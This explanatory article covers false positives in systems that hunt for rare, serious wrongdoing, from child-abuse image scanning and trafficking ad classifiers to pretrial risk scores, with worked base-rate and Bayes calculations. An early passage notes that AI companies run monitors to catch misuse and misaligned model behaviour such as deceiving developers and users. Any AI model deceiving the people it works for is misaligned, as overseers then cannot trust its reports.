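# Harms from false positives when AI systems look for rare, serious wrongdoing

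## What do these detection systems do, and what is a false positive?

Police forces, banks, online platforms and AI companies use software to search large volumes of data for signs of serious crimes such as child sexual abuse, human trafficking and planned violence. No staff could read every message or check every payment, so the software picks out a small share for people to examine. It marks these with a flag, an automated signal that an item, account or person may be involved in wrongdoing. A false positive is a flag on something or someone not involved in the wrongdoing the system looks for.

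AI companies now apply the same approach to their own products. They look for misuse, where a person uses an AI model to prepare or commit serious harm, and for misaligned behaviour, where the model acts against what its developers and users intend, for example by deceiving them. The software that does this, called a monitor, reads a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags suspect cases.

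### From data to action

The search for images of child sexual abuse is a good example of the usual steps, because companies have done it for more than fifteen years and European law requires some of them to publish figures. Suppose someone in Germany sends a photograph through a webmail service run by an American company. The company holds the picture, the sender's user name, the time of sending and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. European privacy law lets the company scan the picture under a temporary exemption, which runs until April 2028 according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

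Software then turns the picture into a score, or into a match or non-match. The company chooses a threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers scanning by Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo, explains how that choice affects the detection of grooming, the solicitation of children for sexual purposes. Raising the threshold puts fewer innocent conversations in front of reviewers but misses more real grooming, while lowering it does the reverse, and each company decides which error it would rather make.

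People review what the systems flag, but the amount of review varies. Google told the Commission that in 2023 its staff looked at every suspected new image before reporting it. For copies of images already on file, the companies say trained reviewers carry out audits.

If the company concludes that the picture shows abuse, it makes a referral, meaning it passes the case to the police or another authority. American law requires platforms to report such material, once they become aware of it, to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. According to Pfefferkorn's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, NCMEC tries to work out where the user is, may also try to locate the victim, and sends the report to the police in the right country. In Germany, the report goes to the federal criminal police, the BKA. According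 to a BKA infographic, its officers check whether the content is criminal under German law, find out which local force is responsible, and hand the case over.

To get a name from an IP address, the local police force asks the internet provider which customer was using it at that moment. Officers may then visit, search the home, seize devices or make an arrest. The company that hosts the account can also act against it without involving a court or the police. Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU in 2023 on child-safety grounds.

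A bank that looks for trafficking follows much the same steps, but it examines payments instead of pictures and reports to a financial regulator or police unit.

### Matching, classifying and scoring

Some systems look only for material that someone has already identified. Hash matching computes a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of verified abuse images. Cryptographic hashing finds exact copies, and perceptual hashing also finds cropped, resized or filtered ones. The fingerprints come from child protection organisations, hotlines and the platforms' own earlier finds, according to Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Hash matching cannot find images that are not yet on the list, but it rarely confuses one image with another. The European Commission cites an estimate, from testing, of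 at most one false positive in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool.

Companies use classifiers to find new material. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort material into categories. A label is the recorded answer that the program learns from or is tested against. It reflects somebody's judgement, which can differ from the ground truth, meaning what really happened. A classifier's flag is therefore evidence that a picture resembles pictures that people labelled as abuse. This is weaker evidence than a match, but it is the only kind available for a picture nobody has reviewed before.

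Other systems build a risk score from indirect signs of a crime, such as the pattern of an account's payments, the wording of an advert for sex that might point to trafficking, or the way an adult's messages to a child develop. Grooming detection tools work roughly this way, rating a conversation on a series of characteristics and combining the ratings into one estimated probability. According to the Commission's report, they pick up patterns "without being able to deduce the substance of the content". Many of these signs also appear in innocent people's behaviour. Frequent small cash deposits and friendly messages to a teenager are legal, whereas possessing an abuse image is itself illegal in most places.

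Companies usually combine the methods. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Separating fact from fiction* compares the result to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. The comparison works well for missed cases, but the effect on false positives depends on how the layers are combined. If any single layer can raise a flag, each new layer adds its own false positives. If a second layer, such as a human reviewer, must agree before anything happens, there are fewer false positives, but some real cases are missed too.

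### The basic error terms

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 accounts are involved in the wrongdoing. That share is far higher than in practice, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not involved | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of screened cases that involve the wrongdoing (here, 100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flags that are right (80 of 125, or 64%).

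The same 45 accounts therefore yield two very different error figures. Both are accurate, so a defender of the system can report that it flags only 5% of innocent users, while a critic can report that 36% of its flags are wrong. The gap widens as the base rate falls, and real base rates are tiny. Microsoft screened 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified a little over 26,000 as abuse material, about one in 370,000.

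Published figures often blur these terms. Yubo gives the "accuracy" of its grooming detection as 87%, meaning that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged cases. This is the tool's precision, and it doesn't show how many groomers the tool missed or what share of innocent users it flagged. The Commission's report also repeats a figure from Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, whose classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Neither number can be calculated from the other without the base rate. They would happen to agree in a test set like the table, where 99% precision would mean about 0.8 wrong flags for 80 right ones, and 0.8 of 900 innocent cases is roughly 0.1%. On a service where one item in hundreds of thousands is illegal, a tool with a 0.1% false positive rate would have precision far below 99%.

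Published error rates for hash matching are also hard to compare. Google reported that human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54%. This rate isn't directly comparable to the PhotoDNA estimate of one in 50 billion, because Google divided by flags and the PhotoDNA estimate concerns chance errors by a different tool. At PhotoDNA's rate, it would take about 500 billion innocent images to produce ten errors, so Google's ten more likely came from looser matching or from entries on the list that a reviewer would not call abuse. The Commission's report gives no cause. Meta divided the items it restored after appeals by all the items it had acted on, which gave 0.12%, but this method treats a wrong flag as correct if the user never appeals.

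### Three mistakes under one name

People use "false positive" for mistakes that have little in common except that an innocent person may pay for them.

Sometimes the system misreads the material. FlokiNET's *Stories from the Secure Uplink* reports that in May 2025 the BKA notified the hosting company that one of its servers was distributing images of child abuse. The videos were a conversation with the film composer Hans Zimmer and a song by Plácido Domingo, and the server had been offline for about six months. Anyone who watched the videos could have seen that they contained no abuse. FlokiNET says it asked for an explanation and received none, so it is unclear whether software or a person made the error.

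In other cases the system identifies the material correctly, but there is still no crime. A classifier that flags a parent's photograph of a naked toddler in the bath has recognised a naked child, as its makers intended. The law also differs between countries, so an American company may report something that is legal where the user lives. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), a joint release by the German interior ministry, the police and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse, reports that the BKA received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports a similar proportion, with more than 500 tips a day and about half of them not criminally relevant, and calls that half "Falschmeldungen", false reports.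 The word is fair from the point of view of the people reported, but it would be misleading as a measure of how well the software recognises images, since "not criminally relevant" is a finding about German law. Better image recognition would do little for the parent in the example, because someone has to look at the context of the photograph.

Finally, a real crime may be attributed to the wrong person. This can happen even when the detection software works perfectly, if an error occurs later, when police match an IP address to a customer. Providers reassign addresses among customers, so a correct match requires the right time as well as the right address. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from the British office that oversees surveillance powers, describes an inquiry into the sharing of indecent images in which the official who looked up the address selected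 2019 as the year instead of 2018. Police obtained a warrant and arrested and interviewed a customer who had nothing to do with the case. They noticed the mistake four months later, after a forensic examination of the customer's devices had found nothing. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* describes a grooming inquiry in which officers questioned the occupants of an unconnected address because the IP address they had received was cut short. The telecoms operator had warned of the problem in a declaration attached to the data. The commissioner judged that the visit caused no significant harm, so it does not count among the year's serious errors.

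These mistakes can be about a file, an act or a person, and totals that mix the three are hard to interpret. Totals of reports are also hard to interpret because they don't count people. Sweden told the European Commission that one police case can correspond to several company reports about the same user. That may partly explain the drop in the German figures. The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times from the roughly 106,000 relevant tips of 2024, its president said in heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

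### What sets rare, serious wrongdoing apart

Banks also run software to detect stolen credit cards, and it wrongly flags many genuine payments. The bank can text the customer and learn within a minute whether they made the payment. Customers want to help, the bank collects thousands of reliable labels a day, and a wrong flag causes an awkward moment at a till.

Very little of this applies to grave crimes, because offenders hide them and victims often cannot or do not report them. Leonie Kirschstein, a psychologist at a support centre for abused children in Cologne, says in DW's *Germany records rise in sexual violence against children* (2026) that many of the cases the centre handles never reach the police, especially when the children are very young. An unflagged account may therefore still belong to an offender, so nobody can fill in the "not flagged" column of the table with confidence.

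Investigating flagged cases is slow and expensive too. Pfefferkorn's report, which draws on interviews with 66 people including police officers, platform staff and defence attorneys, finds that two CyberTipline reports can look nearly identical to an officer, even though investigating one may reveal nothing further while investigating the other leads to evidence of hands-on abuse. The officer has to investigate both to tell them apart.

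Unlike tumours in medical screening, offenders also react to detection. Someone who knows about fingerprint lists can make new images whose fingerprints aren't on any of them, and generative AI has made that easier. Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

Missing a real case may leave a child with an abuser. Everyone who handles a flag feels that pressure, and it can weaken the checks that would protect an innocent suspect. Stanley Burnton, the British surveillance commissioner quoted in International Times' *IP address errors lead to wrongful arrests*, found that serious errors were "relatively more common" in child exploitation cases for this reason. When an IP address led to a home with children, police sometimes skipped the corroboration they would normally seek, because it takes time.

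A false accusation does damage before any court hears the case. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) found 24 serious errors with communications data in Britain in 2017, many of them caused by a wrong phone number or IP address, sometimes off by a single digit. The Independent reported that police searched homes, seized equipment and arrested innocent people over crimes that included child abuse.

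## Why are most flags wrong when the crime is rare?

Suppose a city has a million people, 100 of whom are offenders. The police have software with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 offenders. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent people, or 9,999 people. Of the 10,089 people flagged, 90 are offenders, so the precision is 0.9%.

Most flags are wrong even though the software works as advertised, because innocent people outnumber offenders by 9,999 to one, and 1% of the innocent is a far larger group than 90% of the guilty. Catching the last ten offenders would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Reducing the false positive rate would help much more, raising precision to about 8% at a rate of 0.1% and about 47% at a rate of 0.01%.

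People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test result without considering how rare the condition is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example, breast screening for women over 40. About 1% of the women have cancer. Mammograms detect 80% of those cases (the test's sensitivity) and wrongly flag 10% of the women without cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive once have the disease. Even physicians get this probability wrong, often by giving the sensitivity instead.

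A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common the wrongdoing is. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are by AI, it flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so its precision is about 16%. If half the essays were by AI, its precision would be 95%. A teacher who relied on the 95% figure when only 1% of essays were by AI would accuse about five innocent students for every guilty one.

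### Bayes' rule and the odds form

The same count works for any numbers. Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Among N people, the system raises N × b × s true flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Dividing the true flags by the false flags, instead of by all flags, gives a version that is easier to use:

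odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The odds before the flag are b / (1 − b), and the likelihood ratio is s / f. In the city, the odds that a given person is an offender are 1 to 9,999 before the flag. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Multiplying the two gives odds after the flag of 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is the same 0.9% probability as before.

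The odds form also shows that such a flag is strong evidence. A flagged person is about 89 times as likely to be an offender as someone picked at random, but offenders are so rare that the person is still almost certainly innocent.

### What a second test adds

One remedy is to test the flagged people again. Suppose the second test is as good as the first and fully independent of it, so that an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. It flags 81 of the 90 offenders and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent people, which raises precision to about 45%. Put in terms of odds, a second flag multiplies the 1 to 111 odds that a person is an offender by 90, giving roughly 0.8 to 1. However, the police now miss 19 offenders instead of ten.

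Independent tests are hard to get in practice. For example, both tests might look for frequent small cash transfers abroad, which many innocent people use to send money to their families. If the second test also flags half of the innocent people flagged by the first, for a shared reason like this, about 5,000 of them remain alongside the 81 offenders, and precision is about 1.6%. Among people already flagged, the second test then flags 90% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 1.8 instead of 90.

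Someone who checked the second test on the general public would not notice the problem, since the test could still flag only 1% of innocent people overall. To find it, they would have to try the second test on innocent people whom the first test had flagged. A human reviewer who sees only the information the software used may make the same mistake for the same reason.

Combining detectors can lower precision if the combination flags more innocent cases than a single detector would. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble, which merges the results of several detectors into one verdict. If 1% of images are AI-generated, the single detector's precision is 56.5% and the ensemble's is 12.8%. The ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times higher, and the published figures imply that it catches only about 6% more AI images.

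### Axelsson on false alarms

Computer security researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in, much as a monitor reads the actions of an AI model. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the usefulness of such systems is limited more by their false alarm rate than by their ability to recognise attacks. A longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

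Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about a million log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. One security officer, who has other duties, deals with the alarms.

Even if the system catches every intrusion, its false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 events for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that rate, about 58% of its alarms are real. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are real, and the officer receives about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson wrote that by that point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

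The argument therefore depends partly on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. An officer with three alarms a day has time to check them all, but may stop checking if most of them are false.

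Axelsson then compared the required rate with published test results. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to the required rate, though their detection rates fell sharply on previously unseen attacks. Hash matching and classifiers differ in a similar way. Axelsson also suspected that the tests made the signature detectors look better than they were, because the harmless traffic in the tests closely resembled the traffic used to develop the systems. Axelsson concluded that much work remained before anyone could show whether intrusion detection would meet real-world expectations.

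The required rate of 1 in 100,000 is per event, and a false positive rate means little without its unit. At a rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 1,000 innocent messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. One company's error rate per message therefore can't be compared directly with another's error rate per account.

### How strong would a flag have to be?

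Bayes' rule can also run backwards, from the precision somebody wants to the likelihood ratio they would need. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, did this for the risk scores that American courts use when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. For a target precision p, the odds after the flag must be at least p / (1 − p). Dividing by the odds before the flag gives the bound:

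likelihood ratio ≥ p / (1 − p) × (1 − b) / b

If a flag is right half the time, the first fraction equals 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least as large as the odds against guilt, which are 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1%. The table gives Pollanen's figures, with a last column added for the city of a million people.

| Target precision | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 3% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% |
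|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 | 3,333 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 | 29,997 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 | 89,991 |

In most of the United States, police re-arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. At those rates, a "high risk" flag would need a likelihood ratio of 19 to 49 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that existing tools reach only about 2 to 6. The best evidence comes from data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, who were scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those whom police later arrested for a violent offence and 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The flag was right 47% of the time in this data, which used a broad definition of reoffending and had a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate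 of 3%, the same flag would be right 12% of the time, so a court would detain eight or nine people to prevent one violent offence.

The bound is Bayes' rule rearranged, and Pollanen acknowledges that epidemiologists have long known the relationship. The estimate of 2 to 6 is less certain because it rests on one public dataset and inferences from other published scores. But the tools fall short by a factor of 3 to 25, so a moderate error in the estimate would not change the result.

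A more serious objection is that judges keep the most dangerous defendants in jail, so re-arrest figures for the people they release would understate the true base rate. Pollanen replies that even if the true rate were 6% instead of 3%, the required likelihood ratio would fall only from 32 to about 16.

Developers also cannot fix the problem by recalibrating the scores, as Pollanen proves. Recalibration rescales the scores so that, for example, about 20% of the people with a score of 20% go on to offend. Standard methods keep people in the same order, so the system flags exactly the same people at the matching new threshold as it did at the old one. Its sensitivity, its false positive rate and their ratio therefore stay the same.

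Recalibration can still replace a misleading "90% risk" with an accurate 12%. The proof covers only methods that keep people in the same order. New information can raise the likelihood ratio if it moves guilty people up the ranking and innocent people down, although Pollanen doubts that more criminal history data would raise it enough. Heavy policing can also make these records less predictive by adding risk factors to the files of people who would not offend.

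Developers can also raise the threshold, which usually increases the likelihood ratio because only the most extreme cases remain, but also lowers sensitivity. Pollanen judges that a threshold high enough to give the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern tool, 50% precision at a 3% base rate would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to offend.

### How a high AUC hides poor precision

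Developers often summarise a system's quality with the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A system that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

This definition does not include the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), who showed that precision-based measures change with the base rate, while ROC summaries do not. According to Pollanen, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 might have a precision of about 70% when half the cases are real, 25% when a tenth are, and 10% when 3% are.

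The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In the city of a million, software that catches 90% of offenders needs a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its flags to be correct. The part of the ROC graph with false positive rates below 0.01% makes up one ten-thousandth of its area. Two systems could therefore have the same AUC to three decimal places even if only one of them was useful in that city. Drummond and Holte similarly argue in *Learning to Live with False Alarms* that only the lower left-hand corner of the curve matters for rare events.

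Drummond and Holte propose comparing a system with one that does nothing. Software that flagged nobody in the city would make 100 errors and be right about 99.99% of people. The software in the example makes 9,999 false flags and misses ten offenders, for a total of 10,009 errors. Drummond and Holte show that even an ideal classifier gains little over doing nothing when real cases are very rare and the data are noisy. In one of their examples, the ideal classifier removes 80% of the errors when the two classes are equally common, half when innocent cases outnumber real ones ten to one, and a quarter at fifty to one. These figures treat a missed offender and a false flag as equally bad. If a miss is much worse, they argue, the user has to accept many false alarms, so whether a system is better than doing nothing depends on how bad each kind of error is.

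Models that predict suicide and self-harm can have a high AUC and still have low precision. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The pooled AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, which many developers would call fair to excellent, but precision was only 6% to 17%.

Some of the individual studies reported much higher precision because of how they chose their patients. In a case-control study, researchers pick people who harmed themselves and people who did not, often in similar numbers, which makes self-harm look common. In Edgcomb's 2023 study of children in American emergency departments, 47% of the sample had harmed themselves, and the precision was 90%, with a likelihood ratio of 10.4. At the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm, the same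 ratio gives a precision of about 18%. Any developer who tests a crime detector on equal numbers of guilty and innocent examples will get a similarly inflated figure.

### Searching many attributes at once

The systems described so far each raise a flag based on a single score. Investigators may also search for people who match a suspicious pattern on several counts, such as places visited, payments made and phone numbers called. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why innocent people can match on many of these counts more often than we might expect.

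A system might check people for 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person matches all 15 attributes on a list chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 or more, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 attributes out of 1,000. Innocent people match five on average, and roughly one in 4,400 matches at least 15. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would falsely flag about 226.

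Pollanen treats this as failure because the system is certain to flag somebody innocent. That is a harsh standard, since a false positive rate of 0.02% is very low. If the system also caught all 100 offenders in the earlier example, about 31% of its flags would be correct. With only one terrorist in the city, however, less than half a percent of its flags would be correct.

An agency that buys more data without raising its threshold can go from a few hundred false leads to tens of thousands. If the number of attributes doubles to 2,000 and the threshold stays at 15, the average innocent person matches ten attributes, and the same formula gives about 83,000 false flags.

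The calculation also assumes that the matches are independent, but someone who passes a flagged street on the way to work passes it every day. Pollanen roughly estimates that if a person's habits last about a month, a year of daily observations provides only about as much information as six independent ones. Correlation doesn't change the average number of matches, but it makes very high totals more common, so more innocent people cross the threshold.

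### When a system can still be useful

A system can still detect rare crimes accurately if its false positive rate is low enough. Pollanen gives the example of DNA matching. The chance that two unrelated profiles match is around one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles should have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a coincidental match. Similarly, at the error rate estimated for PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, all of Microsoft's scanning in 2024 would have produced about 0.2 chance errors. These rates cover only coincidental matches, not mistakes such as mislabelled samples.

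Live facial recognition in London also has a very low false positive rate. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers review each alert before they act. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces. The force's own *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* lists 12 false alerts for the previous year, none of which led to an arrest, and more than 2,100 arrests from the technology in total. Most of the system's alerts therefore appear to be right.

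The British Transport Police had a similar false alert rate but a precision of zero. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a campaign group that opposes the technology, reports that the force scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate was again about 0.0003%, although one alert is too few to measure a rate well. The most likely explanation for the lack of correct alerts is that few or no people on the watchlist walked past the cameras.

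Searching a group with a higher base rate helps for the same reason. Spittal and colleagues calculate the precision of a test with a likelihood ratio of 10 in different populations. It would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, and 66% for repeated self-harm within a year among people whom a hospital has just treated for self-harm. If the police in the city had good reason to search only 5,000 people, 50 of them offenders, the original software would flag 45 offenders and about 50 innocent people.

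This gain can be smaller than it looks, because narrowing the group is a kind of first test and may pick people for the same reasons the software does. If police pick people because of their cash transfers, software that also relies on cash transfers will add little. The search also misses every offender outside the group. Even within a high-risk group, the event is rarer over a shorter period. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks, when a prediction would be most useful.

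Prediction within a high-risk group worked better in Chicago. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used police records to predict who would become a shooting victim in the next 18 months. The victimization rate was 0.2% across the city, 0.9% among the 327,181 people with recent police contact, and almost 17% among the 500 people whom the model ranked highest. That implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 22 within the group with recent police contact, well above Pollanen's range for pretrial tools.

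The threshold was so extreme, though, that those 500 people included only about 85 (2%) of the 4,244 people shot in Chicago in that period. The model also predicts victims rather than offenders, and Heller and colleagues chose that outcome partly because it does not depend on whom the police decide to arrest. They propose using the predictions to offer social services and warn against using them to target law enforcement. At 17% precision, five out of six people on the list would receive help they turned out not to need, which is much easier to justify than five unnecessary police searches.

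Finding a few cases reliably is sometimes enough. Drummond and Holte mention a particle physics project that succeeded although background events outnumbered the interesting ones by a million to one. The physicists needed only a small, clean sample and could ignore the rest. A police unit that needs one strong case against a trafficking ring may be able to do the same, but a child protection agency that has to find every victim cannot.

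Investigators can also use flags only to decide whom to check first. If the police in the city check all 10,089 flagged people, they find 90 offenders, whereas checking the same number of people at random would find about one on average. When a check is quick and does no harm, the flags are useful even at a precision of 0.9%.

Spittal and colleagues reject this defence for suicide prevention. They cite a study in which the 5% of mental health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the following 90 days. The scores ranked patients well, but a hospital that reserved its best care for the top 5% would withhold it from more than half the people who went on to die. Using a ranking to allocate investigators' time creates the same problem, because cases near the bottom wait longer or are never examined. Even at the top of the list, only about one check in 112 would find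 an offender, and officers would have to take every check equally seriously.

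## Can online adverts show who is being trafficked?

Tong, Jones and colleagues (2017) write in *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models* that advertisers post tens of thousands of adverts for commercial sex in the United States and Canada every day. Many of the people advertised have chosen the work. Others are victims of sex trafficking, which American federal law defines as using force, fraud or coercion to get someone to sell sex, or getting anyone under 18 to sell sex by any means.

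An online advert does not directly show whether someone is being trafficked. It usually consists of a short sales text, a phone number and a few photographs, and a trafficker may have written the text, invented the age and copied the photographs from somebody else. Anyone who uses adverts to find victims has to infer from this marketing whether the person advertised is free to stop.

Researchers and police have tried counting "red flags", features that investigators associate with trafficking, and training classifiers on adverts that people have labelled. To test either method, researchers need adverts for which they know who really was trafficked, and these are very hard to get.

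### Counting red flags

In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Detecting Human Trafficking* (2017), Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder collected about 20,000 adverts from Backpage, then a leading American site for escort adverts. They turned warning signs from earlier research into 12 yes-or-no features. They looked for text in the third person, which someone other than the escort may have written, and for several women in one advert. They also looked for words such as "sweet", "candy" and "new in town", origins in countries such as China, Vietnam, Korea and Thailand, links to a website or massage spa, and a body weight under 115 pounds (52 kg), because the person might be a child.

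Each feature has a reason behind it, but each also fits many adults who work by choice. A slim Thai woman who advertises with a friend matches three of the features.

Giommoni and Ikwu, who work on online crime at Cardiff University, found that 19% of the adverts they studied contained no indicators of trafficking. They proposed counting indicators as an "effective screening process" that would pick out suspicious cases for more accurate tools to examine. But if one indicator were enough to flag an advert, the screen would flag 81% of them. If 1% of all adverts involved trafficking and the screen missed none of those, only about 1.2% of the flagged adverts would involve trafficking.

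Police can require three or four indicators instead of one, but they then need to know how many victims the stricter rule misses, and they cannot learn that by counting indicators. Giommoni and Ikwu were cautious themselves, and criticised other researchers for overstating the scope of their work by claiming to identify victims online, sometimes in the titles of their papers.

The choice of indicators also depends on whom the researchers ask. The developers of the Sex Trafficking Identification Matrix, a British tool, interviewed 26 experts but no sex workers, according to *Sex Workers As Collateral Damage, Once Again*, a critique by the sex workers' collective SWARM. Sex workers could have told the developers which phrases are ordinary advertising.

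### Labels from expert opinion

A classifier can learn which words and pictures go with a "trafficking" label without being given a list of red flags, but it needs thousands of labelled adverts. For a dataset called Trafficking-10k, Tong and colleagues drew about 10,000 adverts at random from a large archive. Three annotators, two with more than five years' experience of trafficking work and one with more than a year's, looked at one advert at a time and judged whether it was suspicious, choosing from seven answers that ranged from "certainly no" to "certainly yes". They had no information beyond the advert, so each label records an expert's impression of the text and photographs.

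The expert annotators' impressions sometimes differed. On 1,000 adverts that all three labelled, any two of them agreed 83% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.62. Two police officers also labelled some of the adverts, one 500 and the other 100. They agreed with the annotators only 62% of the time, with an alpha of 0.42. Tong and colleagues consider this gap reasonable because the officers knew only local adverts, while the annotators had seen cases from across the country. However, local officers are also the ones who would have to act on the flags.

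Even if the expert annotators had agreed on every advert, their labels could still have been wrong. They found 3,257 adverts suspicious, about 32% of a random sample. If 1% of adverts really involved trafficking, only about 3% of those suspicions could have been right, even if the annotators had caught every case. If 10% did, the maximum would be about 31%. The true share is unknown, so we can't tell how accurate the labels are.

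Tong and colleagues trained a neural network on online adverts. One part processes the text, using word representations learned from a million other adverts, so that it treats "cash" and a disguised spelling such as "@a$h" as similar. Another part processes up to five photographs, and a final part detects combinations of features from the text and images. To train the image part, the team gave every photograph the label of its advert, so an ordinary selfie from an advert labelled suspicious was used as an example of trafficking.

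The network reached a precision of 71% and a sensitivity of 62%. The precision figure means that the annotators had also found 71 of every 100 flagged adverts suspicious, but it does not show how many of them involved trafficking. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 12% and a likelihood ratio of about 5. Even if every label were correct, a flag would raise the probability that an advert involved trafficking from a base rate of 1% to only about 5%.

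Better software would not solve this. Tong and colleagues treat human performance, a precision of 77% and sensitivity of 71%, as the upper limit for the task. A modern language model might get closer to that limit, but training on these labels would only make it better at predicting what the annotators would say.

Alvari and colleagues relied on even fewer opinions. They discarded every advert without a red flag, and one police analyst labelled 200 of the rest, judging 70 to be of interest to law enforcement. The labels therefore could not show whether traffickers also write adverts without red flags. The same analyst then checked the classifier's choices. In an earlier study the team had used two experts, and it switched to one "to reduce the inconsistency". Using one expert made the labels more consistent, but the team could not tell how often a second would have disagreed.

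### Labels from phone numbers and random adverts

If police know that a trafficker used a certain phone number, researchers can retrieve every advert that lists it instead of guessing which adverts involve trafficking. *Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier built this way. The classifier came out of Memex, a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Memex had indexed more than 100 million documents, mostly sex adverts and reviews. Police forces supplied phone numbers and other identifiers from past and recent cases, some of which involved only suspected trafficking.

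Innocent adverts were harder to find, since police do not usually keep files on people who turned out not to be trafficked. The programme paid experts to label some, but this produced too few, so the team picked groups of adverts at random and labelled them all as innocent, assuming that trafficking is rare.

If 1% of adverts involve trafficking, that assumption makes only about 1% of the "innocent" labels wrong, which most classifiers can tolerate. The bigger problem was that the team had collected the "trafficking" and "innocent" adverts in different ways, so the classifier could learn to distinguish the collection methods instead of distinguishing trafficking from voluntary work.

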